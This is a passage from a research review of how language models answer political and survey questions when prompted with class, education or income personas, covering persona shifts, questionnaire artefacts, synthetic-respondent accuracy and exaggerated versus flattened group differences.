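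The roles made almost no difference to the mathematics scores. GPT-5 and Gemini answered every question correctly in every student role. Claude was right 95% of the time as a low-status student and 91% as a high-status one, and a larger run with 45 roles confirmed that difference. Real students show the opposite pattern to Claude's, and Suresh estimates that the richest score about 15.5 percentage points above the poorest. The gap ratio is therefore 0 for GPT-5 and Gemini and about −0.25 for Claude. Suresh suggests that Claude's training to avoid stereotypes may have reversed the pattern, but the experiment didn't test this.

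All three models did respond to the roles on questions about preferences. Their answers differed by status on topics including taking risks, choosing a college, picking a career and spending a windfall, but not clearly on student loans, health insurance or renting versus buying. These results come from only fifteen roles, and measures of association tend to run high in samples that small. The 45-role run, which used only Claude, is better evidence, and it showed differences on nearly every question.

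Suresh did not ask about politics and lists political opinion among the things still to test. Political statements are more like the preference questions than the mathematics questions, since most have no correct answer that would lead every role to the same response. It is therefore reasonable to guess that these models would also change their political answers with status. But some political questions are partly factual, such as whether a tax would raise revenue, and for those the mathematics result may be the better guide.

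### Choosing an option and writing an answer

According to Wright and colleagues, a 2024 study by Röttger and colleagues found that models' free answers can differ greatly from the options they pick on a questionnaire. Most people who talk to a chatbot about politics do not ask it to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree", so a shift in its questionnaire answers might be a poor guide to what they would read.

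Wright and colleagues checked whether this depends on the role. They had another model sort the free answers into agree, disagree or neither, and then measured how far the free answers were from the chosen options:

distance = ½ × (|difference in agree| + |difference in disagree| + |difference in neither|)

Suppose a model agrees with a statement in 80% of its multiple-choice answers and disagrees in 20%, but in free answers it agrees in 50%, disagrees in 20% and takes no side in 30%. The distance between the two sets of answers is ½ × (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.3. A distance of 0 means the percentages are the same in both formats, and 1 means no type of answer appears in both.

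Left-wing roles had the smallest distances in all six models. When Llama 3 answered as a far-right person, its answers in the two formats disagreed 90% of the time. Some of this comes from free answers in which the model refused or took no side, and some from errors by the sorting model, which was right 87% of the time, but neither is likely to explain a figure that high.

A shift is the difference between a model's answers with and without a role, so any questionnaire distortion that is equally large in both cases cancels out. The distances changed with the role, so the distortion is not equally large and only part of it cancels. Questionnaires are still easier to defend as a measure of shifts than as a measure of a model's default lean.

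When Bućan and colleagues explicitly allowed the newer models to refuse, they did so only 1.19% of the time, so they were not generally unwilling to answer. But the researchers note that having to pick a single label may turn hesitant answers into firm ones and make models look easier to sway than they are. The models chose "neutral" for 38% of the statements when given no role, and for just 2% in the extreme left-wing role.

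### The order of the options

Models can also favour an option because of its position or its letter. Debevc and colleagues calculated that a model that always picked the first option on the Political Compass Test, with "strongly disagree" listed first, would score 0 on economics and +4.36 on the social axis. It would therefore appear fairly authoritarian regardless of what the statements were about. They correct for this by asking the questions in four versions, which combine the original and reversed orders of the answers and of the letters, and averaging the results so that position and letter preferences cancel out to zero.

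Wright and colleagues used 420 variations, which changed the role and the instruction but not the order of the options. If a model favoured the first option equally in every role, this bias would again cancel out of the shift. The bias would not cancel out if, for example, the model chose the first option more often when it could not predict well what an upper-middle-class person thinks.

In the later study by Bernardelle and colleagues, reordering the options moved the average score of Llama 3.1 70B by about 0.1 points on the economic axis and 0.05 on the social axis, and that of Qwen 2.5 7B by 0.27 and 0.71. Rewording the prompt had a larger effect, moving even the large Llama by 0.40 and 0.54 points, and Mistral 7B by 1.51 on the social axis. If a model's score shifts by half a point when it is assigned a class, and only one wording was tested, the shift is therefore weak evidence of a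 class effect, whatever the model. It is better to average over many wordings, as Wright and colleagues did.

A stronger reply comes from a 2026 study by Sakhawat and colleagues, which Barmettler (2026) cites in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*. The choice of model explained more than 90% of the variation in their results, and the phrasing less than 2%. Bućan and colleagues put the model's share below 3%. The results seem to conflict because Sakhawat and colleagues changed the wording but not the role, while Bućan and colleagues changed the role but not the wording. Together, the studies suggest that wording matters less than the model, and the model less than a strongly political role. It is still unclear where a class label ranks.

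### From statements to ballots

In his own study, Barmettler raises a different problem, that agreeing with a statement may not predict a vote. He gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, which helps Swiss voters find candidates who share their views. In the National Council, the lower house of parliament, 184 elected members had filled in the same questionnaire. He then gave nine leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the official information on 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026 and told them to vote yes or no. One refused nearly every time, which left eight.

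For each model, he ranked six parties from left to right and calculated the correlation between a party's rank and the model's agreement with it. A correlation of −1 would mean that agreement falls steadily from left to right. The average was −0.77 on Smartvote, the usual left lean. On the referendums it was +0.34, and most models agreed most with the centrist party Die Mitte. A model's position on Smartvote did not predict its referendum votes.

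Barmettler favors the explanation that left-wing parties more often want change, and models become cautious when given a specific bill. Grok 4.20's votes fit this well. It voted no on 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive answer, and on 94% of those where yes was the conservative answer.

The contrast between abstract statements and concrete votes is not clear-cut, because the Smartvote questionnaire also covers specific policies, such as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, and gives arguments for both sides. It offers four answers, while a ballot offers only two. Barmettler concedes that this difference could explain some of the lower agreement, though not the change of direction. The sample of eight models is also small. Bernardelle and colleagues defend their use of the Political Compass Test by citing earlier work by Rozado, who found that models lean the same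 way on many political tests. But those tests are also questionnaires, so the defence doesn't extend to referendums.

Barmettler gave the models no roles, so his result applies to their default political lean, not to how roles shift it. It still matters for class roles, because a model playing a lower-class person might agree more readily that land should not be bought and sold, and then vote against a land reform as it would with no role.

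### What a shift can show

If two prompts differ only in a class label, and the answers differ across many wordings and option orders, then the label caused the difference. Surveys of real people rarely allow such a firm conclusion, because nobody can change a person's class and leave everything else the same.

In the 2024 study by Bernardelle and colleagues, the average position over all 200,000 roles differed from the model's position without a role, so assigning any role seems to shift a model's answers somewhat. Part of the shift for "lower class" may therefore be unrelated to class. Comparing "lower class" with "upper class" removes that part, as long as it is the same for both.

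Löhr and colleagues use "political stereotype" for any difference between a model's baseline answers and its answers in a role, and Wright and colleagues say the effects of the roles they assigned reflect bias. Neither study compared the answers with those of real people in the groups, so the shifts could be too large, too small or about right.

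## How accurately models answer for people of each class and education level

To test whether a model answers realistically in a role, researchers compare its answers with those of real people who fit the description. They usually turn each person's record from an existing survey into a prompt, ask the model a question from that survey, and compare its answer with the person's own. A model prompted this way is called a synthetic respondent. Overall accuracy could look good even if synthetic respondents were accurate for graduates but inaccurate for people who left school early.

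### From a survey record to a synthetic respondent

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) used an early version of the method with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and data from the American National Election Studies, whose participants report how they voted. For each participant, the researchers wrote a short first-person backstory, with one statement for each of up to ten survey answers, such as race, age or party. The backstory ended with "In 2016, I voted for", and the researchers looked at the probabilities GPT-3 gave to words for the Republican and for the Democrat. They counted a Republican vote if the Republican's probability was above 50%.

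GPT-3's synthetic vote matched the real one for 85% of participants in 2012, 87% in 2016 and 89% in 2020, even though its training text ended in 2019. The Republican share of the synthetic votes was also fairly close to the share among participants, at 39% versus 40% in 2012, 43% versus 48% in 2016 and 47% versus 41% in 2020.

These numbers are almost no help in judging accuracy by class, because the backstories included party and ideology but left out education and income. GPT-3 matched the votes of 97% of strong partisans, but only between 53% and 62% of independents who leaned to neither party, not much better than chance. In another test, which did include education, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 a person's answers to eleven interview questions and had it supply the twelfth. The associations between answers differed in strength from those in the human data by an average of only 0.026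 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the researchers did not report errors by education level.

### Two scores that can disagree

Researchers can compare a model's simulated answers with each person's answer or with the distribution of answers in a group, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If 70% of a group supports a policy, a model that always answers "support" matches 70% of individuals but leaves out the minority view. A model that answers "support" at random 70% of the time reproduces the distribution but matches only 58% of individuals (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

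When the answer options have an order, such as "a great deal" to "not at all", most studies compare distributions with the earth mover's distance. This measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. For a question with *K* options,

distance = [ |*F*₁ − *G*₁| + |*F*₂ − *G*₂| + … + |*F*ₖ₋₁ − *G*ₖ₋₁| ] / (*K* − 1)

where *F*₁ is the share of real people who choose the first option, *F*₂ the share who choose one of the first two, and so on, and *G* is the same for the model. Suppose there are four options and everyone in a group chooses the first. A model that always chooses the second has a distance of 1/3, and a model that always chooses the last has a distance of 1. Subtracting the distance from 1 gives a score on which higher is better.

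Groups also differ in how easy they are to predict. In 2012, GPT-3 matched the votes of 97% of Black participants and 82% of white ones. Argyle and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.31 for Black participants and 0.64 for white ones, the reverse of the order for raw accuracy. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 96% agreement for Black participants, almost all of whom voted the same way, and about 50% for white participants. Argyle and colleagues warn that kappa is unreliable when a group is nearly unanimous, so the reversal doesn't prove that GPT-3 was worse at predicting Black voters. But it does show that raw accuracy is a poor way to compare groups. If graduates agree with each other more than non-graduates do on some question, any method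 will seem to predict graduates' answers better.

### Whose answers a model gives by default

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared the answers models gave when not assigned a role with those of 60 groups of Americans. They used 1,498 questions from Pew surveys and nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Four were base models, trained only to predict text. The developers had further trained the other five on human demonstrations of good answers or human ratings of answers.

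The base models' answers were closest to those of people with low incomes and little schooling, while the answers of the later OpenAI models trained with human feedback were closest to those of people with high incomes and a lot of schooling. The table compares the base model davinci with text-davinci-003, the newest model in the study, using the distribution score just described.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Drop |
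|---|---|---|---|
| Did not finish high school | 0.801 | 0.684 | 0.117 |
| Postgraduate education | 0.775 | 0.716 | 0.059 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.069 |

The newer model, text-davinci-003, matched all four education groups less closely than davinci did. The closest group changed because the drop was uneven, about twice as large for people without a high school diploma as for postgraduates. One reason for the general drop is that text-davinci-003 usually gave a single option a probability of more than 99%, while real groups are almost always divided.

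Only two of the five models trained with human feedback, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were closer to postgraduates than to people who had not finished high school. AI21's model was still closer to the less educated group, at 0.812 against 0.789 for postgraduates. The results therefore don't show that human feedback generally makes models answer like graduates. The table also isn't a clean before-and-after comparison, because text-davinci-003 was not built directly on davinci. Santurkar and colleagues point out that the groups closest to OpenAI's later models resemble the people OpenAI had reported hiring to rate answers, many of whom were young and had degrees. They don't say that the raters caused the change, because OpenAI had not published who worked on the models it sold.

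The base models' closeness to poorer people is also hard to interpret. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that these models imitate similar pools of internet writers. But ada, the smallest model, with 1/500 as many parameters as davinci, scored highest for every income and education group. A weak model tends to spread its probability over all the options. If people with less schooling also spread their answers more widely, ada could be close to them without having learned anything about their opinions.

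Santurkar and colleagues then asked the models to answer 500 contentious questions as members of 22 groups. For each question, they kept whichever of three wordings worked best, which favors the models because choosing the best one requires knowing the real answers. Most models' answers came somewhat closer to those of the groups they were playing, but the differences between groups remained. When playing each group, text-davinci-003 scored 0.742 for college graduates and 0.732 for people without a high school diploma. Davinci still scored lower for college graduates (0.853) than for people without a diploma (0.877).

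### Education in Chile, income in the United States

*Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys* (Abeliuk, Gaete and Bro, 2025) is the study with the most detail on class. The researchers built synthetic respondents from a Chilean survey and from 660 participants in the 2020 American National Election Studies. The profiles included education and socioeconomic group along with age, gender, religion, ideology, party and other traits. The researchers tested several models and examined Llama-13B most closely because it performed best.

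They compared it with a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees. Each tree sorts people by a series of questions, such as whether they are religious or over 60, and the method predicts the answer that most trees give. The table shows the percentage of individuals each method predicted correctly.

| Question | Llama-13B | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential vote, 2020 | 88% | 92% |
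| Chilean presidential vote, 2021 | 69% | 90% |
| Abortion, US | 61% | 70% |
| Abortion, Chile | 52% | 97% |
| Chilean constitutional referendum, 2022 | 65% | 92% |

The researchers trained the forest on the same people whose answers it then predicted, which gave it a large advantage over Llama. They meant its accuracy as an upper limit on what anyone could achieve with the data, so it isn't a fair standard for judging Llama. Its 97% accuracy on abortion in Chile seems too high to be the limit of what a profile reveals, so the forest probably memorised many individual answers.

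Llama made more errors for Chileans with little education. Averaged over the three Chilean questions, it gave the wrong answer for 38% of men with low education and 25% of men with high education. For women, the figures were 42% and 35%. Llama was also less accurate for lower social classes. These patterns remained after Abeliuk and colleagues divided Llama's accuracy for each group by the forest's. In the United States, the gap between education levels was much smaller, and accuracy was about the same for every class.

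Dividing by the forest's accuracy is meant to correct for some groups being harder to predict. But a forest that has memorised answers can do well even on people whose opinions have little to do with their background, so the correction may be too small. Training the forest on half of the respondents and testing it on the other half would have been more informative. The study's results make it likely that Llama was less accurate for less educated Chileans, but they don't show how much of the gap another method could have avoided.

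Abeliuk and colleagues also separated education from income with a regression that held the other traits constant. In Chile, the odds of a correct prediction were 40% lower for people with low education than for people with high education, and income made no clear difference. If Llama predicted 70% of a highly educated group correctly, for example, it would predict 58% of otherwise similar people with low education correctly. The lower accuracy for Chile's lower classes may therefore be mostly due to education and other traits that go with class.

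The American result was the other way round. The odds of a correct prediction were 39% lower for people with low incomes than for people with high incomes, and education had no clear effect. This evidence is weaker because the sample was small and the income effect was only just significant in a regression that estimated 13 effects. The estimate for low education was also so uncertain that the effect could be as large as in Chile.

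In Chile, the effect of education depended heavily on politics. Among people who gave no political identity, those with low education were about as easy to predict as those with high education, but among people on the left, low education cut the odds of a correct prediction by almost 80%. A plausible explanation is that the model answers for anyone labelled "left" as an educated left-winger would, on abortion as well as on the presidency. It would then mispredict people who are on the left for economic reasons but have traditional views on abortion. Abeliuk and colleagues found a similar problem with left-wing Chileans who were religious.

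The researchers also removed traits from the profiles to see how each affected accuracy. For the American presidential vote, accuracy was 88% with every trait, 87% with only the political traits and 61% without the political traits. Leaving out education lowered accuracy by 1 point on that question, 3 points on the Chilean presidential vote and 4 on the referendum. Leaving out the socioeconomic group lowered it by 2, 4 and 3 points, respectively. So a high score with a full profile mostly reflects how well a model uses party and ideology, and a model could get one even if it predicts the effects of class very poorly.

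### When the profile leaves out politics

Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, avoided this problem by leaving out party and ideology. They used 31 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, and profiles of its American respondents. The profiles gave each person's gender, age, education, employment status, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity. They asked two fairly small models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, every question once with the profile and once without.

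Adding the profile made almost no difference to overall accuracy. Llama's went from 37.0% to 36.6% and Qwen's from 39.1% to 39.8%, while random guessing would have scored 27.3%. The results by education and income vary more.

| Group (approximate number of people) | Llama, no role | Llama, in role | Qwen, no role | Qwen, in role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower education (45) | 32.9% | 36.2% | 33.7% | 36.1% |
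| Middle education (1,130) | 35.8% | 35.8% | 37.1% | 38.5% |
| Higher education (1,150) | 38.4% | 37.5% | 41.3% | 41.3% |
| Low income (510) | 34.7% | 36.6% | 36.9% | 38.5% |
| Medium income (1,600) | 37.9% | 36.7% | 39.8% | 40.3% |
| High income (200) | 37.1% | 37.3% | 40.0% | 40.5% |

Without a role, both models matched the answers of people with higher education best and those of people with lower education worst. With a role, the difference between these two groups shrank from 5.5 to 1.3 points for Llama and from 7.6 to 5.2 for Qwen. Most of the change came from better answers for the lower group, which has only 45 people, so the exact size of the change is unreliable. The middle and higher groups are large enough for a meaningful comparison, and the difference between them also shrank in both models but did not disappear.

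Occupation had a smaller effect. Qwen was right 41.8% of the time when playing professional and technical workers, 40.0% for service workers and 37.4% for unskilled workers. Without a role, it was right more often for unskilled workers, at 39.1%. But there were only 79 unskilled workers, and Llama's accuracy for them rose slightly with the role.

Random guessing is the only baseline here that doesn't depend on the models. It scores about the same for every education level because its score depends only on the number of options, so we can't use it to tell whether people with less education disagree more among themselves. Taday Morocho and colleagues also collected only one answer per question for each respondent, so they could not measure how much the results would vary between runs.

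Larger models don't necessarily do much better with this kind of profile. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 and the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 to simulate 100 World Values Survey respondents from around the world. When the models answered directly, their accuracy on political questions was 35% to 41%, only slightly above chance.

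To look for the reason, Yu and colleagues tested whether the models could argue different sides of each question. They had the models write several claims about it from the viewpoint of a single trait, such as "lower education". The models argued different sides on all the religion questions and 60% of the gender questions, but on only 15% of the politics questions. For example, they wrote arguments in favor of video surveillance in public places from every viewpoint.

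Even when the models produced conflicting claims, they had trouble using them. One real respondent, a man born in the 1970s with a middle level of education, agreed that university matters more for a boy than for a girl. The model playing him strongly disagreed, and cited his education and generation as part of the reason. Yu and colleagues say training on human feedback makes such positions hard to move. This is plausible, but they did not test the same models without that training. They also did not report errors by education level.

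### A favoured group or a favoured answer

Boelaert and colleagues (2025) argue against a fixed bias towards educated people, which the evidence so far might suggest. They used the World Values Survey to build synthetic respondents and concluded that the favored group varies by model and topic, with no group favored consistently, a pattern they call "machine bias". Da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) reproduced the study in *Population Fidelity* and reported that most of a group's error depends on how far its real answers are from the model's average answer.

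A model that answers the same way for every group can appear to favour one of them. Suppose that in 60% of its answers a model agrees that most people can be trusted, whether it is prompted to answer as a graduate or a non-graduate. If 60% of real graduates and 35% of real non-graduates agree, the model will seem to represent graduates much more accurately, even though it has learned nothing specific about either group. On the next question, its usual answer might be closer to the non-graduates' answer, and the apparent favouritism would reverse.

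da Silva and colleagues extended the study to newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They sorted survey respondents in five countries into 687 groups, each with its own combination of country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. The models answered four questions, about happiness, religious attendance, trust in other people and position on a left–right scale. With several versions of most models and two ways of collecting answers, there were 164 sets of results.

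Accuracy barely differed by education. The average distribution score was 0.760 for groups with low education, 0.766 for middle and 0.769 for high. The gap is much smaller than in the Chilean study or in Taday Morocho and colleagues' no-role results. The scoring may partly explain this, because if less educated people disagree more among themselves, a model will be wrong about more individuals even when it gets their distribution right. The questions also differ, and only one of these four is about politics.

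da Silva and colleagues compared the models' scores of around 0.77 with those of a very simple method. It used the average answer of all the groups in the survey as the prediction for every group, ignoring education and everything else. This method matched or beat the models in 157 of the 164 cases, and no model beat it on the left–right question. A model can therefore get a high score without distinguishing a graduate from someone who left school at 14. A pollster without a survey couldn't use the simple method, because the average comes from the survey itself.

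To test whether the models could tell groups apart, da Silva and colleagues measured how much each pair of groups differed in the survey and in the model's answers, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings of pairs. A correlation of 1 would mean that the pairs were in the same order in both, and 0 would mean no relationship. The median was 0.06. When they compared only groups with the same level of education, the average was 0.11 for low education, 0.07 for middle and 0.08 for high. All of these correlations are weak, and the slightly higher figure for low education comes from only about 51 groups.

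Newer models have improved on some topics but not clearly on politics. Da Silva and colleagues combined accuracy with the size and pattern of differences between groups to give each model a score from 0 to 1. On religious attendance, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.73 and an older OpenAI model, davinci-002, scored 0. On the left–right question, Terra scored 0.27 and davinci-002 scored 0.32.

Machine bias and an educated lean are compatible. Santurkar and colleagues and Taday Morocho and colleagues found the lean across many questions, in answers given without a role. If a model's usual answer is closer to graduates on most policy questions, it will match graduates best on average, even though other groups are closer on some topics. Santurkar and colleagues found that the later OpenAI models they tested were closest to liberals overall but closest to conservatives on religion. The closest group was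 steadier for education than for ideology, and models trained with human feedback tended to be closest to the same education level across topics.

According to *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026), Qu and Wang (2024) also found that accuracy varies with the subject of the question, and that models represent minority groups less accurately. A claim that a model "understands" graduates better than other people should therefore specify which questions it covers. The evidence for such a claim is strongest when models answer American surveys without being given a role, and much weaker when they play a described person.

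### Asking for the whole group, and training on surveys

Researchers who only need the distribution of a group's answers can ask a model to estimate it directly instead of simulating individual members. Gong and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini what percentage of a group would choose each option on 84 policy questions, and also had it answer 20 times as a member of the group. They compared both results with a survey of about 60,000 Americans. The direct estimate was closer to the survey distribution in 77% of 1,680 comparisons and needed far fewer requests. The groups were defined by race, gender and ideology, so it is not yet clear whether asking directly also works better for class and education.

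Training a model on survey answers has been less successful. Abeliuk and colleagues trained Llama-13B on other Chilean survey data, which raised its accuracy on the presidential vote from 69% to 71% but lowered it from 65% to 63% on the referendum and from 52% to 50% on abortion. da Silva and colleagues trained six models on German or Mexican answers to questions that were not in their test. When answering for Mexican groups, the models trained on Mexican answers moved closer to the national average but got no better at telling the groups apart, and their combined score fell slightly.

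## Whether models exaggerate or flatten political differences between groups

A model can get a country's average opinion about right and still misjudge how far apart the country's social groups are. Some studies find that models exaggerate the gap that exists between groups of people, and others find that models flatten it, making it smaller. Two detailed studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions even though both tested Llama 3.1 8B, so the choice of models can't be the only reason for the disagreement.

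### Groups too far apart

*A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to simulate the 2020 presidential election in 21 American states. The synthetic voters had 11 traits, including education, occupation and income, but no stated politics. When the researchers only asked how each person would vote, the Republican share was 23 points too low on average. Adding the parties' policies and the candidates' biographies cut the error to 15 points. In the most accurate version, GPT-4o first estimated how liberal or conservative the person was, then voted as someone with that ideology, and the average error fell to 5 points.

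The simulation got the state totals nearly right but greatly exaggerated the differences between groups. Trump led among men by 2 points in a Pew survey of real voters and by 47.6 points in the simulation. Since the totals were nearly right, the simulated women must have leaned heavily towards Biden. Yu, Ye and colleagues report similar exaggeration by race, age and education.

Having GPT-4o guess ideology first may be part of the cause. Among real voters, each step towards the conservative end of a seven-point scale multiplied the odds of voting Republican by about 4.6, according to the researchers' regression, compared with about 2,300 in the simulation. Suppose that men with a certain profile are slightly more likely to be conservative than liberal. If GPT-4o labels nearly all of them conservative and then has nearly every conservative vote for Trump, it turns a slight conservative tendency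 into a near-certain Trump vote. The same process could exaggerate the effect of having a degree in the liberal direction.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, looked for exaggeration in opinions as well as votes. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two sizes of Llama on questions from two surveys. Ten questions, on topics such as abortion, gun permits and confidence in banks, came from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study. The prompts for these gave each person's age, sex, race, highest degree, region, political views and party. Another 16 questions came from the World Values Survey in 63 countries, and their prompts included education and country but nothing political. The models either chose one answer or gave a probability for each option.

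The researchers first checked whether the models predicted individuals' answers better than simple methods did. They fitted the simple methods to half of the respondents and tested them on the other half, so none could score well by memorising answers. On the American questions, a lookup table that returns the most common answer among people with similar traits was right 58.9% of the time, and a logistic regression was right 62.2% of the time. The language models scored between 49.6% and 58.9%. On the World Values Survey, the table was right 38.8% of the time, while the models scored 17% to 25% when they had to choose one answer.

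Chen and colleagues measured exaggeration using eta-squared (η²), the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains. It is 0 if every group has the same average answer, and 1 if the groups differ but everyone within a group answers alike. Their "stereotyping index" is the model's η² minus the human η², so a positive value means the group label predicts the model's answers better than it predicts people's.

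The index was positive for almost every model and type of prompt. In the most extreme case, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks but up to 67% of the variation in a model's answers. On whether women should stay at home while men work, political views explained about 10% of the variation among people and 60% to 69% in the models. These figures are for political views stated in the prompt, not education. Sonnet, the more capable model, had a higher index than Haiku.

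Chen and colleagues also measured the gaps between groups directly. For each question, they calculated the percentage of each group that answered at the high end of the scale, then subtracted the lowest percentage from the highest. Sonnet's gap was typically 2.3 times the human one on the American questions and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey. Across the four models, the typical figures ranged from 1.3 to 4.7, which the researchers summarise as two- to fourfold inflation. Sonnet also gave the highest percentage to the wrong group in half of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones.

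They give no separate results by degree, but one of their examples is about education. The question asked whether the government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone or people should provide for themselves. Real education groups differed by less than 5 points, while the groups Sonnet simulated differed by 74. The human gap may be small partly because the figure combines 63 countries, and education could push opinions in different directions from one country to another.

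The typical results are less reliable than the dramatic ones, because the human figures come from the full surveys and the model figures from about 100 respondents per question. Small samples make groups look different by chance. If a model's answers were unrelated to politics, seven political groups in a sample of 100 would still give an average η² of 6/99, or 0.06. The median index on the American questions was only 0.03 to 0.10. If five education groups of 20 people each chose between two answers at random, the highest and lowest groups would differ by about 25 points. But chance cannot explain the difference between 1.5% and 67%, and it could produce a 74-point gap only if some of the education groups were tiny.

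### Groups too close together

Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, found the opposite problem. They used two surveys of Americans, one by Pew in 2019 on economic inequality and one by the International Social Survey Programme in 2023 on national identity, immigration and trust in institutions. Eleven models with downloadable weights answered both surveys, and three commercial models, including GPT-6.1 Terra, answered only Pew's. Each prompt contained eight of a real respondent's answers to other questions and usually a profile of 15 traits, including education and income but not party or ideology.

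The researchers compared pairs of groups, such as people with high and middle incomes. They kept only pairs whose real answers to a question differed by at least 5 points and by more than chance would explain, which left about 2,550 differences. A model reproduced a difference if its answers for the two groups differed in the same direction and met the same two criteria.

For the median downloadable model, the typical gap ratio was 0.21 in both surveys, so a 20-point gap among people would shrink to about 4 points in the model's answers. The ratio varied widely between models. On the Pew survey, it was 0.01 for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.64 for GPT-6.1 Terra and 0.85 for Gemma 4 31B. Larger models reproduced more differences than smaller ones from the same family, but the best reproduced only about 60%.

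A statistical model given the same information reproduced 82% of the Pew differences, at a typical ratio of 0.74. It had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to other people's answers to the same questions. Even so, its success shows that most of the language models left much of the information about group differences in the profiles and earlier answers unused.

Wang and colleagues then divided the Pew questions into those about a person's own circumstances, such as debts and savings, and those about attitudes, such as what the government should provide or why inequality exists. The median model reproduced 76% of the differences in circumstances but only 22% of the differences in attitudes. The table gives the results for education and income, averaged over the eleven models.

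| Groups and questions | Human differences | Models reproduced | Models reversed | Statistical model reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education, circumstances | 103 | 84% | 2% | 97% |
| Education, attitudes | 120 | 28% | 9% | 75% |
| Income, circumstances | 92 | 83% | 3% | 99% |
| Income, attitudes | 90 | 42% | 9% | 83% |

The same contrast appeared among differences of 20 points or more, where the median model reproduced 92% of differences in circumstances and 34% of differences in attitudes. The smaller size of the attitude gaps therefore does not fully explain why models reproduce fewer of them. Wang and colleagues suggest that circumstances follow closely from income, age and education, while attitudes vary widely within every group. They call the division between circumstances and attitudes exploratory, since part of the idea came from looking at the results by race.

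The income differences that models produced were closer to their real size than most other group differences, with a typical gap ratio of 0.71. This figure slightly overstates how well models reproduce political differences, because about half of the income comparisons in the Pew survey were about people's circumstances rather than their views. A model that correctly shows richer people with more savings may still be wrong about their views on what the government should provide.

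Models sometimes reversed a difference between groups instead of flattening it. Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for ensuring an adequate income in retirement, but seven of the eleven models showed atheists as more likely to say so.

### Following the label

When a model does reproduce a gap between rich and poor, the gap could come from the income in the profile or from what the prompt reveals about each person. Wang and colleagues separated the two with a reassigned-profile test:

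1. Keep each respondent's eight earlier answers in the prompt.
2. Shuffle the profiles, so that nearly everyone's answers appear alongside another person's income, education and other traits.
3. Have the model answer the question.
4. Calculate the gap twice, first grouping the answers by the income shown in the prompt, then by the respondents' actual income.

When the model's answers are grouped by the income shown in the profile, a gap between groups comes from that label. When they are grouped by the person's actual income, it comes from the person's earlier answers. One question asked whether people owned stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. Among real respondents, those with incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely to own them than those with $30,000 to $50,000. In the median model, the gap was 51 points when answers were grouped by the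 income shown and 2 points when grouped by actual income. If the earlier answers came from a rich person but the profile gave an income of $40,000, the model mostly answered like someone with that income.

Label-following, which means answering from the group label more than from what is known of the individual, was common across the Pew survey. The median model reproduced 36% of the human differences when the researchers grouped answers by the profile shown, and 12% when they grouped them by the respondents' real traits. For the other survey, the figures were 25% and 12%.

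Following the label can be reasonable, since the model could not detect that the profile was false and income is a good guide to who owns stocks. The statistical model also followed the reassigned labels, but it made more use of the earlier answers and reproduced 27% of the Pew differences between groups defined by real traits. The test therefore shows where the gaps between groups in a model's answers come from, but not whether they are wrong. It still weakens the common defence that synthetic respondents reproduce known differences between groups, because a model can do much of this from the label alone.

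### How the same answers can look exaggerated and flattened

Eta-squared depends on the gap between groups and also on how much people within each group differ. For two groups of equal size, whose averages are a distance *d* apart and whose members all vary by the same standard deviation *s*,

η² = (*d*/2)² / [(*d*/2)² + *s*²]

The first term, (*d*/2)², is the variation between the groups, and *s*² is the variation within them. The invented figures below are for a question with answers from 1 to 5.

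| Invented figures | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Average of group A | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Average of group B | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Gap | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Standard deviation within each group | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| η² | 0.04 / 1.48 = 0.027 | 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.10 |

The model flattens the difference according to the gap ratio, which is 0.5, but exaggerates it according to the stereotyping index, which is about +0.07. The results differ because the model moves the groups closer together but makes the members of each so similar that the label explains almost four times as much of the variation.

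Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "flattening". Wang and colleagues use the word for shrinking gaps between groups, as the rest of this discussion does, but they note that earlier work used it for groups whose members look too alike. Flattening in the earlier sense raises η².

In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave models each person's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers to one American survey showed both changes. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 2.23 times the human gap, and the standard deviation within each party was 0.41 times the human figure. Party explained 7.56 times as much of the variation as it did among people. If party explains 10% of the variation among people, the formula gives about 36% for the wider gap alone and about 77% once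 the smaller spread is included. Much of party's apparent influence on the model's answers therefore comes from reduced disagreement within each party.

However, the formula can't fully reconcile the studies. Bang and colleagues found that the party gap itself was too wide, and Chen and colleagues reported inflated gaps as well as a higher η².

### Different questions, prompts and scores

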